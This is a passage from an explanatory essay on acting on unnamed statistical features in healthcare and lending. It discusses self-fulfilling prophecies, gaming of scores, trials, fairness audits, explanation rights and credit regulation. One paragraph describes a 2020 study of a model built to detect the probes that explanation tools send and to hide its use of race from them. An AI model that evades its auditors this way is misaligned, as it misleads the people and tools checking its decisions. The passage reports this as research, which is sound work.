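Caruana (2022) points out in a set of slides that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer, which wants to forecast what will happen under normal care. A doctor has to correct the model before using it to decide whom to send home.

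The same problem affects models in use today. British doctors use a score called QRISK3 to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. It estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but some people in the data started taking statins during those ten years. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) warns that someone may therefore have a low score because similar people took statins, rather than because they can do without them.

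### The same pattern in an unnamed cluster

Suppose the project had instead grouped its patients using an embedding model and k-means. One group, cluster 7, mixes people with asthma, lung disease and past chest pain, and has a death rate of 5%, compared with 11% overall. The asthma rule looked wrong to doctors because they know what asthma is, but they would have no expectations about cluster 7, so its low death rate wouldn't surprise them. The cluster would also pass external validation at any hospital that sends the same patients to intensive care. Deleting the asthma column might not help, since inhaler prescriptions also indicate who has asthma.

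The analysts could still find the problem without naming the pattern if they had a record of each patient's treatment. If 80% of cluster 7 had gone to intensive care, compared with 15% of other patients, they would have good reason to suspect that the care explained the low death rate. This check misses unrecorded care, and it can't show how many of the patients would have died at home.

Names don't guarantee that anyone will notice, either. "Chest pain" and "chronic lung disease" are perfectly clear, and the original project still missed them.

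### High risk and high benefit

A nurse with time for 1,500 calls may not do the most good by phoning the patients most likely to return, because a call may help other patients more. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied this problem in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, with more than 53,000 community college students in New York. The college system sent randomly chosen students texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

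The researchers then used the results to work out whom to remind if only half the students could get reminders. Choosing the students least likely to apply did worse than choosing at random, because reminders did more for students who were already fairly likely to apply. The best method gave priority to students with a middling likelihood of applying. It achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, while reminding a random half would achieve about 50%.

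Risk is often a useful guide to whom to help. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that helping the people at highest risk tends to work better than choosing at random, and that choosing by benefit could work better still with accurate estimates of benefit. Such estimates are hard to make because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) describes an advertising experiment in which a model trained only on people who hadn't been shown the ad was better at finding people the ad would influence than a model built to estimate the ad's effect.

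An explanation would be more useful to the nurse than a name. A phone call could fix the problem if patients in C return because they mix up their doses, but it may do little if they return because their hearts are failing.

### The hopeless cluster

Suppose an intensive care unit finds a cluster of 1,000 patients, half of whom received a demanding treatment. Of the treated patients, 30% survived, compared with 10% of the untreated. The two halves were otherwise alike, so the treatment caused the difference in survival. But the unit sees only the 20% survival rate for the whole cluster, labels the cluster hopeless and stops the treatment.

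Of the next 1,000 patients in the cluster, 10% survive, which is 100 people instead of 200. Anyone who checks the forecast will find that these patients did at least as badly as predicted, which seems to confirm that treating them would have been a waste.

The forecast's AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, even improves. If the unit has another 1,000 patients, of whom 60% survive both before and after the change, the AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.77 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. If the unit then retrains its model, the forecast for the cluster drops to 10%. The new data contain no treated patients from the cluster, so the unit can't detect the mistake from them.

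*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient with failing lungs and an earlier stem-cell transplant. A model puts the patient's chance of survival at 9%, but the hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. Patients like this one go without it and die, so the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. Even if ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out that it could now save them.

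van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model can harm patients without losing any accuracy. They considered one treatment and one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour is growing fast, under these conditions:

- before the model, doctors gave the treatment to everyone or to no one;
- afterwards, they treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, which includes one group and excludes the other;
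- the share of patients in each group stays the same;
- each group includes some patients who survive and some who don't, both before and after the change.

If a treatment helps both patients with a good forecast and those with a poor one, and doctors now give it only to those with a good forecast, the model's AUC can't fall. If everyone used to get the treatment, patients with a poor forecast now do worse, so using the model has harmed them even though it appears at least as accurate as before. This holds however well or badly the model did on past data, so a successful external validation doesn't protect against it.

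The theorem doesn't cover the hopeless cluster, because only half of its patients received the treatment beforehand. The arithmetic shows that the same thing can happen there, but van Amsterdam and colleagues leave the general result for such cases to future work.

A good decision can also make a model look inaccurate. Suppose the nurse's calls cut the return rate in cluster C from 18% to 8%, while everyone else's stays at 6%. Being in C now barely predicts who will return, and a manager who looks only at accuracy might cancel the calls.

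*Calibration*, a different measure, requires that, for example, 20% of the patients given a 20% chance of survival do survive. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it can't have changed either group's outcomes. Each group's treatment either stayed the same or made no difference. In the hopeless cluster, the forecast was 20% and survival was 10%, so a careful calibration check would have detected the gap. But it couldn't have shown whether the cause was the new policy or, say, the arrival of sicker patients.

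### When people change the feature

The patients in C have nothing to gain from being in it, but when a loan or a welfare payment depends on a feature, people have a reason to change it. Economists call the result Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family who learn that a model uses the number of books in a home to predict how well a student will do. They buy more books, but their child may not learn any more.

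Officials can manipulate a score too. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) studied the poverty score that Colombia used to decide which households qualified for welfare. Once local officials had the formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at the eligibility threshold. The break was larger where mayoral elections were closer.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in Kenya in which researchers built an app that recorded how people used their phones, as some digital lenders do. The app paid people if it predicted that they had a high income. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), participants who could see the weights in the rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, while those who couldn't often changed it in the wrong direction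 or not at all. The researchers in Kenya also tried rules that allowed for how hard each behaviour was to fake, and these did substantially better than standard ones.

### Is a secret or unnamed feature harder to game?

The Kenyan result suggests that secrecy helps, at least at first. Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret for this reason, according to *Strategic Classification* (2015). But a rule can leak, and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that secrecy leads people to try to learn the rule and game it. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), Shao, Xie and Yang studied a model in which people who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past ones. They showed that hiding the rule can leave the decision-maker worse off than publishing it. *Bayesian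 Strategic Classification* (2024) found cases where revealing part of the rule is best.

A feature can be unnamed without being secret, or secret without being unnamed. A bank could publish every weight in an embedding that nobody can describe, or it could hide the fact that it counts late payments. Applicants have a harder time sharing tips about an unnamed feature because they can't tell each other what to change. But anyone who can query the model repeatedly can make small changes to an application and look for ones that raise the score, without knowing what the feature means.

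How hard the inputs are to change probably matters more than whether the feature has a name. A man can't change the tissue in his biopsy, but if an insurer paid hospitals extra for every patient in cluster C, their staff could learn by trial and error which diagnosis codes put a patient there.

Some signs of gaming are visible in any score. The break that Camacho and Conover found at the threshold would have stood out even if nobody had known what the score measured. An institution can also track how many cases fall into each cluster and how those cases turn out.

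It's harder to work out why a feature has changed when nobody can name what it measures. If families start reporting twice as many books, an investigator can visit some of them and count. If the seventh number in an embedding goes up, the cause could be gaming, new customers or a software update, and there is nothing obvious to check. Lee and Zrnic point out in *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) that the drift a model causes is usually mixed with drift from other causes. Retraining may not end the problem, because people can respond to the new model as well.

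### Randomising the decision

An institution can test whether acting on a feature helps even if nobody can name the feature. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of a program that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warns doctors about patients at high risk of death. The trial involved 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be very small. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but the researchers don't yet fully know how the alerts reduced deaths.

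This goes further than the prostate test's validation, which used a trial that had randomised the hormones but not the use of the test. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found no other randomised trial that reported fewer deaths as its main result.

Deploying a good predictor doesn't always help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advice guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. A non-randomised study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropouts suggested that the system had little or no effect. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers.

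The invented hospital could phone a random half of the 1,500 patients in C and a random half of 1,500 patients outside C. The comparison would show whether the calls help and whether they help patients in C more. But with 750 patients in each half of C, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points. If the calls cut returns from 18% to 15%, the trial would probably not reach statistical significance.

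Randomising case by case can also mislead because the same people handle cases with and without a prediction. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might ignore the score, and the trial would then understate the effect the score could have in regular use. A trial can also overstate the effect. For example, doctors who act on every alert in a trial may start ignoring alerts when the full system sends twice as many.

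Van Amsterdam and colleagues' preferred remedy is to randomise whole groups, so that some doctors have the model for all their patients and others for none. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends randomising whole sites when colleagues may influence each other's opinion of the tool or compete for the same limited resources. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients and their treatment may have changed.

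### Staged introduction and held-back groups

A hospital that can't afford a separate trial can introduce the calls one ward at a time, in random order, and each month compare the wards that have started with those that haven't. This is more reliable than comparing one ward before and after the calls begin, because a mild winter would affect all the wards. Without a random order, the wards with the keenest staff would go first, and they may differ in other ways.

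The comparison ends when the last ward starts using the prediction, and problems that take longer to develop, such as gaming, may appear only after that. In Colombia, the break at the threshold appeared only once local officials had the formula.

The hospital can keep a comparison group by never calling a random tenth of the patients in C. If 18% of them still return while the rate among the others falls to 8%, the cluster still predicts returns and the calls are working. If both rates fall, something else has changed. The hospital can also use data from the uncalled patients for retraining, since the calls haven't affected it, as long as staff don't make up for the missing call in some other way.

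But a tenth of C is only 150 patients a year. If 18% of them return, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 24%, so it could take several years to notice a gradual change. And if the calls work, the hospital is withholding help each year from 150 people at high risk of coming back.

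## May people be judged by categories nobody can describe?

A trial can show that phoning the patients in cluster C reduces returns to the hospital on average, but not that the hospital is treating people fairly, because a feature may predict well partly by picking out patients of one race or sex. People can at least guess what else a named feature such as "postcode" might reveal, but they have to run tests to find out what an unnamed one reveals.

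### Race in an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, which most radiologists think nobody can do. In external validation, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers then tried to find out how the networks did it. A model given only patients' body-mass index had an AUC of 0.55, and one given age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. The networks did just as well on patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Hiding the brightest areas, such as bone, made little difference, and the networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole.

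The networks also performed well after Gichoya and colleagues filtered out the broad shapes in the images until no anatomy was visible. They did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. The researchers couldn't identify anything in the images that explained these results, so the features remained unnamed, although the researchers knew what they predicted.

They doubt that the networks were detecting differences between hospitals, because in two of the datasets all patients were X-rayed in the same place and by the same process. But part of the signal may come from how staff take and process the images. In 2024, William Lotter reported that these factors influence how well networks recognise race in chest X-rays, and that allowing for them made diagnostic errors less unequal.

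The result holds better for some kinds of data than others. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race less accurately and did not carry over well to other institutions. They seemed to work by detecting known differences between the patient groups. But *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

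A network that can learn to find race won't necessarily use race when it looks for pneumonia. But *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the X-ray study, reports that the finding also held for models trained on clinical tasks. It warns that if a model used race to misdiagnose every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images "would not be able to tell". Gichoya and colleagues also point to earlier research in which chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. Those earlier researchers found this by comparing errors between groups, which doesn't require knowing what any feature means.

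### Auditing an embedding

An auditor can start by trying to predict the trait. The invented hospital could train a simple classifier to predict race from the 64 numbers, using patients whose race it has recorded, and test it on patients it held back. A high AUC means that any model built on the embedding could use race, but an AUC near 0.5 means only that this classifier could not predict race better than chance.

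The auditor can then compare the rule's mistakes across groups. Suppose that 200 of the 800 patients who returned last year speak little English, and that cluster C contains 34 of them and 236 of the other 600. The phone rule would reach 17% of the returning patients who speak little English and 39% of the rest. Patients who struggle to talk to doctors may have less detailed records, which would make them harder to place in the right cluster.

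Not every kind of error can be equal. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out that for any yes-or-no forecast

false-alarm rate = hit rate × (1 − precision)/precision × p/(1 − p)

Here p is the share of a group who return, and the hit rate is the share of those patients whom the forecast flags. Precision is the share of flagged patients who do return, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-returning patients whom the forecast flags. If a forecast has a hit rate of 60% and a precision of 50% in two groups, its false-alarm rate is 6.7% in a group where 10% return and 15% in a group where 20% return. The auditor therefore has to decide which mistake does more harm. For a free phone call, the worse mistake is probably missing someone who needed it, while for a loan it may be refusing someone who would have repaid.

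If the audit finds a problem, analysts can try to remove the trait from the embedding. They calculate the average embedding for each of two groups, draw an arrow u of length 1 from one average towards the other, and replace each patient's embedding x with

x − (x·u)u

where x·u is how far x extends along the arrow. The two groups now have the same average embedding, so any weighted sum of the numbers also has the same average in both.

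But the trait can survive in other forms. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. One group is split equally between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other equally between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no arrow between the averages to remove. Yet the product of the two numbers still identifies each person's group, because it is 1 for everyone in the first and −1 for everyone in the second.

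Something similar happens in practice. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg examined word embeddings from which other researchers had removed the direction that separated "he" from "she". They took the 500 words that had leaned most male and the 500 that had leaned most female, and used k-means to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the male and female groups with 99.9% accuracy before the removal and 92.5% afterwards.

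All of these methods need a record of who belongs to which group. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, except for home loans and a few other cases, so auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Combinations of traits are even harder to check, because ten yes-or-no traits can combine in 1,024 ways, which would leave the hospital with about ten patients per combination. Auditors also won't check traits that nobody thought to record, such as whether a patient looks after a disabled relative.

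### Groups with no social name

Suppose a bank turns each loan applicant's record into an embedding, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and refuses everyone in cluster 3. In the past, 20% of borrowers in that cluster defaulted, compared with 5% of the rest. The bank has audited the cluster and found no link to race, sex, age or any other trait it has on record. The people in cluster 3 may still feel the bank has wronged them.

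In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) calls the categories that algorithms sort people into "algorithmic groups". Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others are based on data that means nothing to a person, such as mouse movements or single pixels. In Europe and North America, discrimination law protects these groups only if someone can link them to a group it already protects, such as women or an ethnic minority, and Wachter thinks this is rarely possible.

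Wachter first considers whether the law could add algorithmic groups to its list of protected characteristics. The law tends to protect characteristics that people can't change or shouldn't have to, that are irrelevant to the decision, that have a history of oppression, and that matter to people's social identity. Algorithmic groups usually fail these tests. Nobody has persecuted the members of cluster 3, who don't know that they belong to it. The bank also doesn't regard them as inferior, an attitude that Wachter finds the law usually treats as part of what makes discrimination wrong.

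Her case for protecting them anyway rests on what discrimination law is for. Scholars disagree about its ultimate aim, but they broadly agree that it should protect people's access to basic goods and their freedom to plan their lives. A student who knows that a university selects on grades can study harder. An applicant in cluster 3 has nothing comparable to work on, so belonging to the cluster might as well be a trait they were born with. Wachter calls this *artificial immutability* and traces it to five sources:

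- opacity, because applicants can't see how the bank sorts them;
- vagueness, because what they can find out is too unclear to act on;
- instability, because the cluster's boundary may move when the bank retrains its model;
- involuntariness and invisibility, because they never chose to join and may not know they have;
- the lack of a social concept, because there is no word for what they have in common.

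One objection is that every rule creates a group. A bank that requires an income of $30,000 creates a group of people who earn less. If all such groups deserved protection, lenders would have to defend every cut-off in court, and the law might do less for people who face prejudice in many parts of their lives. Wachter can reply that an applicant can see an income threshold and try to reach it. But that reply suggests a different remedy, making the bank disclose its criteria and letting applicants challenge them. Wachter's proposals partly overlap with this remedy because they build on earlier work on a right to reasonable inferences.

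Her standard may also be too strict. She wants decision criteria to be stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable, and she thinks AI makes this effectively impossible. That seems too pessimistic about stability, because a bank can freeze its cluster centres. But if she is right about the other three requirements, her standard would rule out many accurate models along with the arbitrary ones.

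In 2022, the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman took a position between these views. They argued that an arbitrary decision by one firm isn't usually a serious moral wrong, but becomes one when the same arbitrary rule shuts people out across a whole field. Suppose five banks each refuse 20% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five buy the same embedding and refuse the same cluster, the chance is 1 in 5. On this view, cluster 3 needs more scrutiny as more banks adopt it.

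### The credit scores that predicted car crashes

Lawmakers faced a milder version of this problem long before modern embeddings. In the 1990s, American insurers began using credit records to price car insurance. Drivers who paid bills late tended to make more claims, but nobody knew for certain why.

In a 2019 study, the sociologist Barbara Kiviat examined how state lawmakers and regulators argued about these scores. Insurers said the scores predicted claims and that charging people according to their risk was fair. Officials wanted to know what paying bills had to do with driving. One suggested answer was that people who are careful with money also drive carefully. Another was that people short of money are more likely to claim for minor damage that others would pay for themselves. In 2007, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that the scores predicted claims but found too little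 evidence to choose between the explanations.

Kiviat found that officials wanted a cause mainly to judge whether people deserved the higher price. To them, overspending seemed a fair reason to charge someone more, but losing a job or falling seriously ill did not. Some states therefore allowed the scores but told insurers to make exceptions for people whose credit had been hurt by events such as job loss or serious illness. A few, including California and Massachusetts, did not let car insurers use credit records at all.

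The officials could write those exceptions because they knew what went into the scores, even though nobody had explained why the scores worked. A credit score is calculated from items such as missed payments, so a driver can show that the missed payments began with a stay in hospital. Nobody could write a similar exception for cluster 3 without knowing what puts people in it.

The FTC also tested whether the scores were standing in for race. Using them raised the average predicted risk of Black drivers by 10.0%. The FTC then refitted its model with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income included, to separate their effects from that of the credit score. When it predicted claims without using those three, the increase was 8.9%. Only about a tenth of the effect came from the score acting as a proxy, and the rest came from a link between credit and claims that also held within each group. The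 scores still raised the predicted risk of Black drivers more than that of white drivers, and the test doesn't show whether insurers should be free to use scores with that effect.

### Unreadable rules and senseless rules

In 2018, the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguished two complaints that people often confuse. A rule is *inscrutable* if nobody can follow how it turns inputs into an answer, even with full access to it. It is *nonintuitive* if people can follow it but can't see why it should make sense. The insurance scores were nonintuitive, because a clerk could read the formula and still not see what late payments had to do with crashes.

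The bank's rule has both problems, because few people could understand the network that produces the embedding and nobody can see why being in cluster 3 should matter.

Selbst and Barocas thought that lawyers and engineers had concentrated on inscrutability, and that solving it would often only reveal a rule that made no intuitive sense. Someone who learns that a bank refused them because of their car's age understands the rule but may be no closer to accepting it. Intuition isn't a reliable test of a rule either, since one reason to use machine learning is to find patterns people would not have guessed. Selbst and Barocas therefore wanted institutions to document how they built a model and why they thought its rules were acceptable, so that others could challenge those choices. For cluster 3, a bank could record why it chose those data, what it tested and which alternatives it rejected.

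### Refusing credit in the United States

An American lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under § 1002.9 Notifications, as published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the lender must state the principal reasons, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

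"You fall in cluster 3" would almost certainly fail this test. The applicant learns no more from it than from being told that their score was too low, and the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". But lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. Under the official commentary, for example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to credit. Lenders can therefore comply with Regulation B without explaining why a feature matters, but they would struggle to comply if they couldn't name it.

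The commentary also suggests a way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average and reports the factors where the applicant fell furthest short. If an applicant gets 10 points for time at their address, where the average is 15, and 5 points for payment history, where the average is 30, the main reason is payment history. If a lender applied this method directly to an embedding, the main reason might be "the seventh number". To give a useful answer, the lender would have to work out which entries in the applicant's record had affected that number.

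The CFPB used to offer more guidance on complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the standard checklist of reasons that many lenders use. It advised lenders not to tick the nearest box if it didn't describe the real reason. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

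The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The circulars interpreted Regulation B without adding to it, so the duty to give specific reasons remains. But lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the regulator applies that duty to complex models.

The rules on proxies have changed more. Under Regulation B's former *disparate impact* test, a lender could break the law without meaning any harm if its policy hit a protected group harder and had no legitimate business justification. A new rule removed this test from 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, but a lender whose unnamed cluster happens to exclude mostly Black applicants now has less to fear from the federal regulator, and so less reason to audit the cluster.

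That may not last, because courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups asked a federal court to restore the old protections (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). States can also set their own rules. New Jersey has a new rule on disparate impact, which lenders are suing to block because they think it pushes them towards decisions based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

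### A ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The customer, known as CK in the court papers, asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result. It replied that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was good.

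In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This right covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. However complex the model is, the firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Providing the formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither would be short and clear enough to help the person contest the decision.

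The judges also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A firm that wants to protect a secret has to show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Telling a person "You fall in cluster 3" would not satisfy this ruling, because it leaves out which data the bank used. But the judges suggested that telling the person how much different data would have changed the result might be enough, and a bank can do that without naming the cluster.

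Suppose the bank uses only two numbers, years at the current address and late payments in the past year. The centre of cluster 3 is at (1, 4) and the centre of cluster 2, whose members get loans, is at (4, 1). An applicant with two years and three late payments is at (2, 3). The applicant's squared distance is 1² + 1² = 2 from the centre of cluster 3 and 2² + 2² = 8 from the centre of cluster 2, so the bank refuses the loan. With one late payment instead of three, the squared distances would have been 10 and 4, and the applicant would have got the loan. Four years at the address instead of two would also have been enough.

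The bank can calculate this even if it doesn't know what the people in cluster 3 have in common. With an embedding, it would have to change entries in the record, run the model again and see how the output changes. This works best when the entries themselves have names. If the model uses mouse movements, a true answer might be that the applicant should have moved the cursor differently.

Such answers also leave out a lot. The bank could mention the late payments and not the address, or choose whichever change sounds most reasonable. The change it describes would alter the decision but may have no effect on whether the person repays.

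### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right, which applies to a list of high-risk uses that includes judging people's creditworthiness. According to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

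Article 86 covers decisions based on a system's output even if an employee makes the final choice, so it could help people who fall outside the GDPR right because a bank clerk approved their refusal. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. Naming cluster 3 would probably not be enough here either, because a label that nobody can interpret does not meaningfully explain why the bank refused someone.

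It is less clear when people can start to use this right. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date. But in July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed part of the Act. The main requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the list.

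The amended *Article 113* delays the first three sections of Chapter III, but the right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX. On a literal reading, that right has applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them is delayed. A bank could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. The amended text doesn't settle this, so applicants are safer relying on the GDPR for now.

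### What bank supervisors want to know

Bank supervisors are concerned instead with whether a bank understands its own model well enough to avoid losing money. From 2011, American supervisors expected banks to document the theory and logic behind their models. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

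Under the new guidance, checking a model's theory "may be important for some models". For others, using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with alternatives may be more practical. Banks should still test models on new data, watch for declining performance, and have people with enough independence and authority challenge the results. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover generative AI.

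Cluster 3 could pass this kind of review without a name. The bank would need to show that the default rate holds for new applicants and that someone is monitoring it. The FDA took a similar approach when it authorised the prostate test without asking what the image features represent. The banking guidance isn't enforceable, so supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Even if the bank satisfies its supervisor, its refusal letter must still meet Regulation B.

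### What reasons are worth

If 1,000 applicants fall in cluster 3 and 20% would default, a bank that refuses them all turns away 800 people who would have repaid. A reason gives them something to dispute, such as an error in the bank's data. In a study published in 2013, the FTC helped about 1,000 consumers check their credit reports. One in five had an error that a credit agency corrected after a complaint, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. An applicant who is told "three late payments" can check whether there really were three, but one who is told only "cluster 3" doesn't know which line of the file to check.

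Corrections help the bank too, since it wants to lend to people who will repay. If many applicants dispute the same reason, the bank may discover a fault in its records that affects everyone in the cluster.

People who have to give a reason will usually find one, whether or not it is true. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When the researchers asked them why they had chosen it, none mentioned its position. A loan officer may be no better at explaining a refusal, so replacing the model with a person wouldn't guarantee accurate reasons.

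Software can also produce false explanations. In 2020, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a program that classified people by race alone. Popular explanation tools feed a model slightly altered cases and measure how its outputs change. The program detected these artificial cases and classified them by harmless features instead, so the tools often failed to identify race as the deciding factor. The researchers designed their program to deceive the tools, but a bank could mislead applicants by accident. If it uses a language model to label the features in its lending model, it may send applicants a label that is too broad or wrong.

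Demanding reasons can also make decisions less accurate, and some of the harm may fall on applicants. Refusing cluster 3 avoids 200 defaults but turns away 800 people who would have repaid. Suppose the bank switches to a rule it can explain, such as refusing anyone with more than two late payments, and has to refuse 1,500 people to avoid the same 200 defaults. Everyone it refuses now gets a clear reason, but 1,300 of them would have repaid, 500 more than before.

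The loss may be much smaller than that. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain opaque models that predicted who would repay a home-equity credit line. Cynthia Rudin and her team at Duke University submitted a model that people could read in full and that was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried. But the contest data came in 23 named columns, so the result doesn't show what a bank would lose by giving up an embedding of raw payment histories. The card-fraud embedding by Chandrahas and colleagues had mixed results, so a bank would have to compare the two kinds of model on its own applicants.

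## Is a good track record reason enough to act?

A bank has to give reasons for refusing a loan, even if its model has predicted defaults well. Most decisions don't require this. A hospital can phone the patients in a cluster, or a fund can buy a share, only because the pattern has worked so far. Philosophers disagree about whether a good track record is reason enough.

### Aspirin and lithium

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. Doctors prescribed it for more than seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have used lithium to steady patients' moods since the mid-twentieth century, and they still aren't sure why it works.

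In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used these drugs to argue against demanding explanations from medical AI. He thinks people who demand them have something like engineering in mind. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand loads and materials very well. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease, so their theories are often less reliable than the results of trials. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that women lived just as long after smaller operations. In another trial, researchers expected beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect smokers and asbestos workers from lung cancer, but the people who took them developed it 28% more often than those on placebo.

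London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models, without proof that they bring some other benefit, is a "lethal prejudice". But he also said that hospitals should use a model only for the specific task it has been tested on, and that trials should compare it with normal care and measure what happens to patients.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a less accurate model might help more patients if doctors understand it, because experts are more likely to reject advice from a program they find opaque. The trials London asks for would show whether it does. Neither side would accept a model on accuracy alone, so they are closer than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests.

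Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) challenge the comparison with drugs in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. They also imagine a model that correctly treats patients from one postcode as at higher risk of serious cancer, because a factory there is poisoning them. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model still recommends surgery for people who don't need it. Doctors would find this hard to notice, because a patient who has had an unnecessary operation looks much like one whose operation succeeded.

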